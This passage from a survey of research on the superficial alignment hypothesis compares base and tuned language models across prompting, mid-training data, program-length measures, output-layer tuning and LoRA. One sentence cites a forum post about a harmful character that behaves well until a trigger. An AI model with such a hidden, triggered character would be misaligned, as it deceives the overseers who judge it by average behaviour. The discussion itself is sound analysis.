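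Tuning appears to add 1.57 points to the smaller Llama model's score with the simple template, but 0.14 with URIAL. For the larger Llama model, the apparent gain changes from 1.34 to −0.07. Lin and colleagues conclude that when the base model is strong, supervised tuning and RLHF may matter less than people had believed, at least for requests like these.

The style of the example answers seems to matter a lot. Plain examples raised the smaller Llama's average by only 0.28. Choosing three similar examples for each request from a collection of 800,000 raised it to 3.72, still well below the score with URIAL's three fixed examples. URIAL also scored 0.6 higher than plain examples on factual accuracy, although its examples contain no facts about most of the test questions. A better opening may have led the model to write more accurate answers, or GPT-4 may have mistaken polish for accuracy. People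 agreed with the model judge in 87.8% of the comparisons that Lin and colleagues checked, but people can also mistake polish for accuracy.

### A wider comparison

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, who had earlier tuned models on Alpaca's longest responses, tested URIAL on more base models in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024). They used MT-Bench, where GPT-4 also grades the response to a follow-up request. The table shows five of their nine pairs.

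| Base model | First response, URIAL | First response, tuned | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The tuned version had the higher average in all nine pairs. On the first response, URIAL beat the tuned version only with Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. Their finding that a prompt can beat tuning may reflect the tuned models they chose. If a developer tunes a model badly, the gain from tuning looks small regardless of what the base model could already do.

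URIAL's examples contain no follow-up questions, which probably explains the low scores in that column. When Zhao and colleagues added a second exchange to each example, the follow-up score of another model, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from 5.31 to 6.44. The tuned version scored 7.73.

They traced much of URIAL's success to decoding settings unrelated to its examples. Lin and colleagues had made every model choose its most probable token each time, and the code they used also lowered the probability of tokens that had already appeared. With these settings, the base version of Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first responses without examples and 7.00 with URIAL. Base models often repeat the question, and penalizing repetition makes this less likely.

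Settings with more randomness could lower the base model's score considerably, but the tuned model did about equally well with all settings. Tuning had made good responses less dependent on the settings. This helps users, but a comparison that uses the base model's best settings doesn't show it.

### What the examples supply

Solved examples in a prompt might reveal an ability the base model already had, or they might supply part of it. Zhao and colleagues removed or mixed up parts of the examples to test what the examples contribute. The table shows first-response scores for the Llama 3.1 8B base model, with URIAL's three examples and with three more added.

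| What the prompt contained | Three examples | Six examples |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Questions only | 4.48 | 5.10 |
| Answers only | 6.83 | 6.98 |
| Each answer paired with another example's question | 5.69 | 2.13 |
| Unrelated answers from the same category | 6.26 | 5.49 |
| Unrelated answers from other categories | 3.73 | 4.36 |
| Questions with their own answers | 6.95 | 7.81 |

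With three examples, the model did almost as well when the prompt contained only answers as when it contained complete pairs of questions and answers. An answer about renewable energy doesn't show how to solve an unrelated programming problem, so the model must have supplied most of the substance itself. This supports the view that the prompt reveals an ability the model already has. But answers paired with the wrong questions often made the model do worse than it did with no examples, so it was also copying patterns from the prompt, including bad ones.

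To choose the three added examples, Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidates, kept the one that most improved the MT-Bench score, and repeated the search twice. Part of the improvement from 6.95 to 7.81 may therefore come from fitting the prompt to the benchmark. On AlpacaEval, the same examples raised the length-controlled win rate only from 7.28% to 8.19%.

The apparent value of tuning also depends on which of these preference tests is used. On MT-Bench, the best prompt brought the base model's first responses within half a point of the tuned version's 8.27. On AlpacaEval, the base model scored 8.19%, far below the 25.0% that Shi and colleagues reported for the tuned Llama 3 8B, a closely related model, though the two groups may have used different test conditions.

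Zhao and colleagues also compared putting high-quality examples in the prompt with tuning on the same examples. With Mistral 7B v0.2, the two methods gave almost identical first-response scores for up to 50 examples, and tuning continued to improve with more. With Llama 3.1 8B, prompting did better with 3 to 30 examples, and tuning needed 2,000 or more to catch up. If a few examples work equally well in either place, they probably have much the same effect, and it would be odd to say that they reveal an ability in a prompt but teach it in tuning.

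On follow-up questions, however, tuning on more examples improved the score, even though every example was a single exchange. Adding more of them to the prompt eventually pushed the score below that of the base model without examples. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prompted model overfits to the style of the examples. Tuning on the same examples seems to have taught the model something more general.

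Tuning still influenced URIAL indirectly. Lin and colleagues wrote the example answers in its prompt to resemble those of ChatGPT and other tuned models, and included the kinds of phrases their analysis had found in tuned responses. The base model's parameters stayed the same, but the people writing the prompt had learned from post-training what a good response looks like. Ouyang and colleagues had also put human effort into their baseline by searching for good examples to show GPT-3.

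Whether a prompt supplies an ability therefore depends partly on how the test is scored. Solved trivia questions show a model little more than the form of an answer, but three polished responses can show it most of the style a judge prefers. A high win rate with URIAL is thus weaker evidence of what the model learned in pretraining than a high trivia score with examples. Success on constraints that the examples do not illustrate would be better evidence, but both studies rely on model judges for their main results.

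### Practice with the kind of question

A base model's score also depends on whether it was trained on similar questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) use the phrase "training on the test task" to mean using knowledge of a test when training a model. This is different from leaking the test itself. A developer who expects a model to be judged on multiple-choice questions might train it on other multiple-choice questions, which breaks no rule. But if one developer does this and another does not, a comparison of their models partly measures this difference in training.

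On MMLU, newer models score higher than older models pretrained with the same amount of computation, so they seem to make better use of it. After Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues adjusted for training on the test task, the newer and older models followed the same trend. The ability to answer MMLU questions had also seemed emergent, meaning that it appeared only in sufficiently large models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that with the adjustment, accuracy began to rise at much smaller sizes and emergence largely disappeared.

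One way to remove such differences is to tune every model on the same examples of the task before testing it. This makes the comparison fairer if some base models were already trained on the task's format and others weren't, even though an untuned model would seem to give the purest measure of what pretraining taught.

The MMLU result supports part of the superficial alignment hypothesis, since familiarity with a kind of question can account for much of what looks like greater capability. But it also weakens a common argument for the hypothesis. If a developer adds multiple-choice practice before releasing a base model, tuning will add little to its accuracy, and a researcher who compares the base and tuned versions will credit pretraining with something the model learned from practice questions. A workshop version of *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* describes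 adding such practice as including task-relevant data in pretraining.

### Instruction data before post-training

Some developers now include such data openly, in a stage called mid-training. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for methods that detect whether a text was in a model's training data, places this stage between pretraining and post-training. The model trains on a smaller, better dataset while the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the parameters, gradually falls. Developers do this to improve particular skills, such as mathematics and reasoning.

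The mid-training mixture for the base models of OLMo 2, an open model family from Ai2, includes 17 billion tokens of FLAN instruction data. Wei and colleagues tuned the original FLAN on about 246 million tokens (30,000 steps with batches of 8,192 tokens). The OLMo 2 mixture therefore has roughly 70 times as much instruction data as they used, though a given OLMo 2 model may not have trained on all of it.

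Researchers disagree about whether this training is part of pretraining. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the developers' report, treats it as the last phase of pretraining and lists the mixture under data for the base model. *OLMo-Detect* assigns the same mixture to a separate stage. An OLMo 2 base model has had no instruction tuning if the order of training decides the question, but a good deal if the content of the data does.

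The next generation continued the practice. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a mid-training mixture of 100 billion tokens. To prepare the model for post-training, the developers included instruction data and "thinking traces", the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer. FLAN data makes up 5.0% of the mixture, and the supervised tuning data for Tülu 3 another 1.1%. Together these are only about a thousandth of all the tokens in the base model's training, but the FLAN portion alone is some 20 times as large as the original FLAN tuning, and it comes late in training. The developers also judged candidate mixtures partly by how well the resulting models responded to post-training.

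This complicates claims about a "base" model under each measure. For accuracy, a base model trained on FLAN data has already encountered many of FLAN's task clusters, so holding a cluster out of later tuning no longer makes its tasks new to the model. A good score without examples is then weak evidence of what a model can learn from ordinary text.

Win rates have a similar problem. Tülu 3's data shows how an assistant responds, so a base model trained on it may need only a short prompt or a few tuning examples to respond that way. Lin and colleagues' token comparison would probably show fewer changed tokens in such a model. Because the developers would have moved some of the tuning to an earlier stage, this result would not show that predicting web pages had been enough.

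For constraint checking, the change affects one of the more striking results in favour of pretraining, in which Pyatkin and colleagues' base models beat the already tuned ones on IFBench. One of these base models was OLMo 2. If they used the released base model, its mid-training had already included instruction data, so its success cannot show that a model needs no supervised examples before reinforcement learning. The other two were Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers did not release the training data, so outsiders cannot check how much instruction data it included.

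Ettinger and colleagues raise this objection to much of the research on reinforcement learning from base models. They cite findings that correcting a prompt template can improve results more than reinforcement learning does, much as a better prompt had removed most of FLAN's advantage in translation. They also trained versions of Olmo 3 by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, including one for precise instruction following. To prevent leaks, they removed material from the reinforcement learning data that overlapped with pretraining or mid-training. This keeps the model from training on the same problems twice, but the model has still practiced following instructions during mid-training.

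Ai2 releases Olmo 3 as it stands at the end of each training stage, so a researcher could ask it the same questions before and after mid-training, with and without examples, and score the responses in all three ways. This would separate the effect of the added instruction data from that of the main pretraining run better than comparing a finished base model with its tuned version. Even the earlier model would have seen some instruction data, since ordinary web pages include questions with answers, as Sanh and colleagues pointed out when they introduced T0.

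## How high the score must be and how little may be added

Suppose a researcher gives Olmo 3 the same questions before and after mid-training. To conclude that the model already had an ability before mid-training, the researcher has to choose a scoring rule, a target score and a limit on how much help the model may get. Without a target, a model that solved one problem in fifty could count as able to do mathematics. Without a limit on help, the researcher could put the answers in the prompt or attach a second, fully trained model that solves the problems instead of the base model.

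The LIMA study inferred that a "rather small" set of examples could "sufficiently" tune a model, but it didn't specify what score would be sufficient or how many examples would count as small. Vergara-Browne and colleagues give a formal definition that includes both a target score and a limit on how much information may be added, measured in bits.

### The shortest program that reaches the target

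In their definition, a task *T* includes its scoring function *S*. A program's score on the task is the average of *S* over the inputs. If θ stands for a model's parameters and δ for the target score, the complexity of the task given the model is

*C*(*T*_δ | θ) = min { len(*P*) : score_*T*(*P*_θ) ≥ δ },

where *P*_θ is a program *P* that can use the model. In words, one considers every program that reaches the target with the model's help, and takes the length in bits of the shortest. The program may contain a prompt, training examples, new parameters or ordinary code, but it can't fetch anything from outside.

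A model is adaptable to a task, for a limit of *b* bits and a target score of δ, if the shortest program that uses the model to reach δ is no longer than *b*. A model that reaches 70% after one sentence of guidance is very adaptable at that target, much more so than one that needs a million varied examples to get there.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues then restate the superficial alignment hypothesis as the claim that many useful tasks would require a long program without a pretrained model, but only a relatively short one with it, even for a relatively high score. They found no principled way to define "short" or "high", so they plot the best score found at each program length.

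Since the scoring function is part of the task, the hypothesis can be true of a model under one score and false under another. For example, a few hundred bits might be enough to give a base model the friendly tone and numbered lists that a judge prefers. Getting the arithmetic right in those responses might take far more bits, and a researcher who measured only win rates would miss this.

It also matters whether the target score is an average. *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, a forum post, argues that a small set of well-behaved examples is consistent with a harmful character who behaves well until some trigger, so tuning on them cannot rule that character out. A model with such a character could still have an excellent average score. Anyone with this worry would need a target for the worst responses, and a program that reached the average target might fall well short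 of that one.

### From half a kilobyte to three megabytes

No procedure can compute the length of the shortest program for every task, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built programs and measured their lengths. Each length is an upper bound, since a shorter program might do as well. They used Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters and SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion. For most experiments, they used the pretrained versions from the end of the first training stage, before mid-training added instruction data.

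Their programs are Python scripts, and standard software libraries don't count towards the length. Some scripts contain a prompt with a few solved examples. Others contain training examples and the code to tune on them, or an adapter, which is a small set of extra parameters trained beforehand. The model itself compresses any text in the script. A token to which it gives probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, so a token with probability one half takes one bit and a token with probability one in a thousand takes about ten. Text the model can already predict therefore takes almost no bits, which suits a measure of what has to be added.

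| Pretrained model | Test | Program length (bits) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | GSM8K, school mathematics | 4,358 | 72.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | GSM8K | about 1.2 million | 78.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | English to French (BLEU) | 3,992 | 34.43 |
| Olmo 3 7B | GSM8K | about 5 million | 67.6% |
| Olmo 3 7B | IFEval | about 25 million | 68.5% |
| SmolLM3 3B | GSM8K | about 50 billion | 58.4% |

The program in the top row takes up 545 bytes (4,360 bits), about as much as a short paragraph. Without such a program, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, so the program raised the larger Olmo's accuracy by at least 42 points. Most of its length is code. The shortest programs generally used a compressed prompt, and if this one did too, the script for prompting the model took 3,704 bits and left about 650 for the prompt.

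The target score makes a great difference. A program almost 300 times as long added only 6 points, and even longer programs brought no substantial improvement. With a limit of 10,000 bits, the pretrained Olmo 3 32B can be said to have already had the ability to solve school mathematics problems if the target is 70%. If the target is 80%, the researchers have no program of any length that supports this claim.

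On IFEval, the researchers also tried to adapt a version of Olmo 3 7B with random parameters and no pretraining. Its best score was 26.6%, compared with 68.5% for the pretrained version. The researchers used the same methods and tuning data for both, so this is strong evidence that pretraining contributes a great deal to constraint following. But the pretrained model needed about 25 million bits, or roughly 3 megabytes, to reach its best score. That is tiny compared with the roughly 24 terabytes of pretraining text, but thousands of times more than the half-kilobyte that worked so well on GSM8K with the larger model.

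A program's length also doesn't measure the work of making it. The longest programs stored adapters that the researchers had trained on a full dataset, which for IFEval meant 37,000 examples. To make the examples, they took 15,000 prompts written in IFEval's style and had a version of Olmo 3 32B, already post-trained on the same prompts, write ten responses to each. They kept the correct responses and removed duplicates. They therefore relied on products of post-training to show what the pretrained model could do, as Lin and colleagues did with their URIAL prompt. They also relied on familiar kinds of constraint, and Pyatkin and colleagues found that success on those carries over only partly to new ones.

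After post-training, SmolLM3's best score rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. For both SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 7B, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits then made little difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and that post-training greatly reduces the help needed to get it.

This conclusion is plausible, but the size of the reduction is uncertain. Both models' post-training included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, so they had already learned some of what a long program would have taught them. The researchers acknowledge that this may explain part of the effect. Both models had also been through mid-training.

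The figure of 50 billion bits for SmolLM3 is also probably far too high. Storing 3 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes about that many bits, so the program apparently contained an entire tuned copy of the model. The researchers put the GSM8K tuning data at only about 30 million bits. A program that stored the data and repeated the training should, in principle, get about the same score at less than a thousandth of the length.

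The scores are a bigger problem for the original hypothesis than the program lengths. No program the researchers tried raised the pretrained SmolLM3 above 58.4% on GSM8K, while post-training raised it to 82.8%. A better program might close that gap, but until someone finds one, the claim that the pretrained model already had the ability to score 82.8% is a guess.

### A weaker hypothesis with better evidence

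Raghavendra and colleagues took the hypothesis to predict that scores would level off early, but their accuracy curves kept rising with more tuning data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues think Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) interprets the hypothesis the same way. They reply that the target score is now part of the hypothesis. Some tasks may need little added information for a good score and an enormous amount for the very highest scores, so a curve that keeps rising does not contradict the hypothesis.

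The reply works for the restated hypothesis, but that hypothesis is weaker than LIMA's. It concerns only "many" tasks, so a single counterexample can't refute it. It also drops the distinction between a capability and a format. A 650-bit program could describe a layout or a method of solving problems, and researchers can't tell which from its length. But they can measure the restated claim, with prompts, small datasets and adapters all on one scale.

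Length is also an imperfect measure of learning because the definition puts no limit on computing time. A short program that contains the rules of chess can play millions of games against itself and become very strong. Similarly, a short program could generate prompts, check the responses for commas and word counts, and train a base model by reinforcement learning for a month. Most people would say that the model had learned something in that month, but under the restated hypothesis the change would count as superficial.

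In a March 2025 post on Interconnects, Lambert objects that small tuning sets improve only a narrow set of tests. He names AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which all reward responses that a judge likes. He thinks this narrowness is why Meta would not train its Llama chat models on LIMA's data alone.

The GSM8K results partly address Lambert's objection, since answers are scored against a key and a very short program still raised the score by more than 40 points. But school mathematics is no longer a hard test, and he was thinking of long chains of reasoning.

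He compares developers with Formula 1 teams to show how much post-training can get out of the same base model. The teams start the year with a new chassis and engine, but they gain more from changes to aerodynamics and other systems during the season than from a new chassis. He cites the model OLMoE, whose average score on his team's post-training tests rose from 35 to 48 between two versions while most of the pretraining stayed the same.

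Much of this disagreement goes away once one separates how much post-training adds to a model from how much it changes the model's performance. Vergara-Browne and colleagues call an adaptation superficial if a short program can produce it. Lambert rejects the word because the effect is large. A half-kilobyte program that more than doubles a model's accuracy is both short and large in its effect. They still have to settle whether post-training ever supplies a wholly new skill. Lambert says this is hard to know, and that it is often safer to assume the model was exposed to the skill in pretraining. That may be sensible advice for a developer, but using it as a rule for interpreting evidence decides most cases in advance.

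### Tuning on answers alone

Win rates give the most striking examples of how little a base model may need. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, tuned two base models on LIMA's responses alone, without the instructions they answered. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) uses nearly the same method and also finds that the tuned models can process instructions.

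Hewitt and colleagues then tuned other versions on a single kind of task, such as writing poems from their titles. The table gives each version's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate against the same base model tuned on LIMA's complete examples, so a version of equal quality would score 50%. The OLMo model is an early version from February 2024.

| What the researchers changed | Llama 2 7B (%) | OLMo 7B (%) |
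|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Tuned on LIMA's responses without instructions | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| Tuned on school mathematics | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Tuned on poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Tuned on short Python programs | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Tuned on recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Tuned on chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| Added three handwritten rules, no tuning | 24.4 | – |

Tuning on responses alone nearly matched ordinary instruction tuning. A response can reveal its instruction by restating it, but fewer than a tenth of LIMA's responses begin with a restatement, and removing these left OLMo's win rate almost unchanged at 43.3%. The OLMo result also addresses the worry that models had already seen instruction data in pretraining. OLMo's developers had not intentionally included any, whereas nobody outside Meta can be sure whether the same is true of Llama 2.

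The handwritten rules are a short program in Vergara-Browne and colleagues' sense. At each step, Hewitt and colleagues multiplied the base model's probability for each token by a probability from their rules,

*p*(*w* | *x*) = *p*_base(*w* | *x*) · *p*_rules(*w* | *x*) / *Z*(*x*),

where *w* is the next token, *x* is the text so far and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. One rule makes the end of the response gradually more likely. Another discourages tokens that the response already contains. The third changes the probabilities of 15 words and symbols by fixed amounts. For instance, it makes "I", "We" and "should" less likely, because base models often used them to begin a mistaken refusal. Removing any one rule lowered the win rate, to between 10.4% and 16.3%.

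Whether the rules produce instruction following depends on the win rate required. Hewitt and colleagues set no strict boundary, but they observe that typical base-model output wins only a few percent of comparisons, while models with reasonable responses win more than about 10%. By the 10% standard, three rules are enough, as is tuning on a few hundred poems. To win 40%, the model needs tuning on LIMA's responses, and to win 50% it needs the instructions too.

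A win rate of 24% is also weak evidence that the winning responses did what the user asked. When someone asked the model with the three rules how US states got their names, its response described the country's size, population and first European settlers. Hewitt and colleagues call the model's three printed answers coherent but consider only the one about the rules of kickball really good. One of the versions tuned on a single task did answer the question about state names, but its answer wrongly stated that Georgia was named after "the King of Georgia". A judge comparing whole responses may still prefer one with this error, but a grader using an answer key would mark it wrong.

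A constraint checker would catch other faults. The version tuned on school mathematics often ended ordinary responses with four hash marks and a number, as the solutions in its training data did. If a user asked for a response that ended with a particular sentence, this habit would violate the request.

Hewitt and colleagues have one piece of evidence besides win rates. They tested how often the untuned Llama 2 assigned a higher probability to the correct response to an instruction than to a response to some other instruction. It did so in 80.4% of cases, compared with 77.4% after instruction tuning. For OLMo the figures were 74.5% before tuning and 74.3% after. They infer that the base models already connect instructions with suitable responses, but give good responses of any kind too little probability to produce them.

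This is a reasonable explanation of why tuning on responses works, but the test mostly requires matching topics. After a request for a tiramisu recipe, a passage about tiramisu is more probable than one about tax law, even if the tiramisu passage is a history of the dessert or a complaint about a restaurant. The test would need alternatives on the same topic to show that the model connects the instruction with what the user wants done.

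### Changing only the output layer

Another way to limit what tuning may add is to restrict which part of the model it can change. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, allowed changes only to the output layer. The earlier layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers *h*, and the output layer multiplies *h* by a matrix *W* to give every possible next token a score. Chen and colleagues replaced *W* with *W* + Δ*W* and trained Δ*W* to bring the base model's next-token probabilities as close as possible to those of Llama 2 Chat. They call whatever the base model gained this way superficial knowledge. The rest of the gain from tuning must come from changes to the earlier layers.

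| Llama 2 version | GSM8K accuracy (%) | True and informative on TruthfulQA (%) | Harmful responses to harmful requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, base | 3.7 | 34 | 66 |
| 7B, tuned on LIMA | 5.8 | 42 | 84 |
| 7B, new output layer | 14.0 | 66 | 0 |
| 7B Chat | 23.0 | 68 | 0 |
| 13B, base | 6.6 | 23 | 80 |
| 13B, tuned on LIMA | 11.4 | 51 | 82 |
| 13B, new output layer | 22.6 | 55 | 0 |
| 13B Chat | 32.4 | 71 | 0 |

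The new output layer reproduced the whole gain in safety and, averaged over both sizes, 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain on TruthfulQA. The superficial share of alignment therefore ranges from about half to all of it, depending on the test. LIMA's thousand examples were enough to win many preference comparisons, but here they made harmful responses more common.

On one GSM8K problem, the new output layer leads the base model to the right method but not the right total. A customer buys pastries by the dozen, for $204, $160 and $330. The base model alone adds up the prices per dozen and ignores how many dozen she bought. With the new output layer, it gets the three amounts right but adds them up to $894. Llama 2 Chat writes almost the same solution with the correct total, $694.

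Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that there is no reason to limit "superficial" to changes in the output layer. When they trained only that layer of Olmo 3 7B, the resulting programs were long and scored low compared with the alternatives. The output layer of Llama 2 7B has about 131 million parameters, or some 2 billion bits at 16 bits each, over 80 times the length of the program that brought Olmo 3 7B to its best IFEval score.

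The two limits can classify the same change in opposite ways. A prompt of a few hundred bits adds very little but affects what every layer computes, whereas a new output layer adds a huge amount but affects only the last step. If a skill appears after a short prompt but not after retraining the output layer, Chen and colleagues would count it as deep knowledge, while Vergara-Browne and colleagues would count it as superficial. Neither is wrong, but length seems the better guide to what pretraining supplied, because a short prompt has little room for a skill that the model lacks.

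### Small adapters and full tuning

Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* that instruction tuning "fails to enhance knowledge or skills", one of the strongest claims on the side of pretraining. They compared ordinary tuning, which changes all of a model's parameters, with LoRA, which trains a small adapter. They took their 800 test requests and GPT-4's rating scale from Lin and colleagues' study of URIAL.

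Models tuned with LoRA differed from their base models mainly in the first few words of each sentence. Their ratings hardly changed when Ghosh and colleagues increased the tuning data from 1,000 examples to 52,000 or 326,000. Full tuning changed the responses much more, but often for the worse. A LoRA model tuned on 1,000 examples got better ratings for factual accuracy and usefulness than a model fully tuned on 326,000. It also did better on medical questions than a model fully tuned on 52,000 medical examples.

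The researchers traced many of the fully tuned models' mistakes to their tuning data. When asked about the longest and shortest words in English, one model reused phrases from training examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. Human experts judged that 87% of the false or unhelpful phrases they examined from fully tuned models came from related training examples, compared with 13.9% for models tuned with LoRA.

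A model tuned on LIMA's long answers would sometimes begin correctly and then invent facts to reach the expected length. When GPT-4 shortened the training answers, the tuned model's responses became more accurate and helpful but had less depth.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one about knowledge and skills. Ghosh and colleagues left out standard benchmarks to study open-ended requests, and they acknowledge that tuning for a specific domain or task might well teach new skills. They did not study RLHF or DPO. Meta's own Llama 2 7B Chat also did better than every model they tuned, and they attribute this to RLHF or to better and more plentiful data. Their results may therefore reflect the public tuning datasets of the time more than tuning itself.

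LoRA looks quite different under other scores. In Ghosh and colleagues' ratings of everyday responses, it taught a model little more than how to begin a sentence, and extra data did not help. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' experiments used newer models and data made for each test. In those experiments, programs with LoRA adapters were the longest on the curves and scored highest, measured by accuracy on GSM8K and by constraints met on IFEval.
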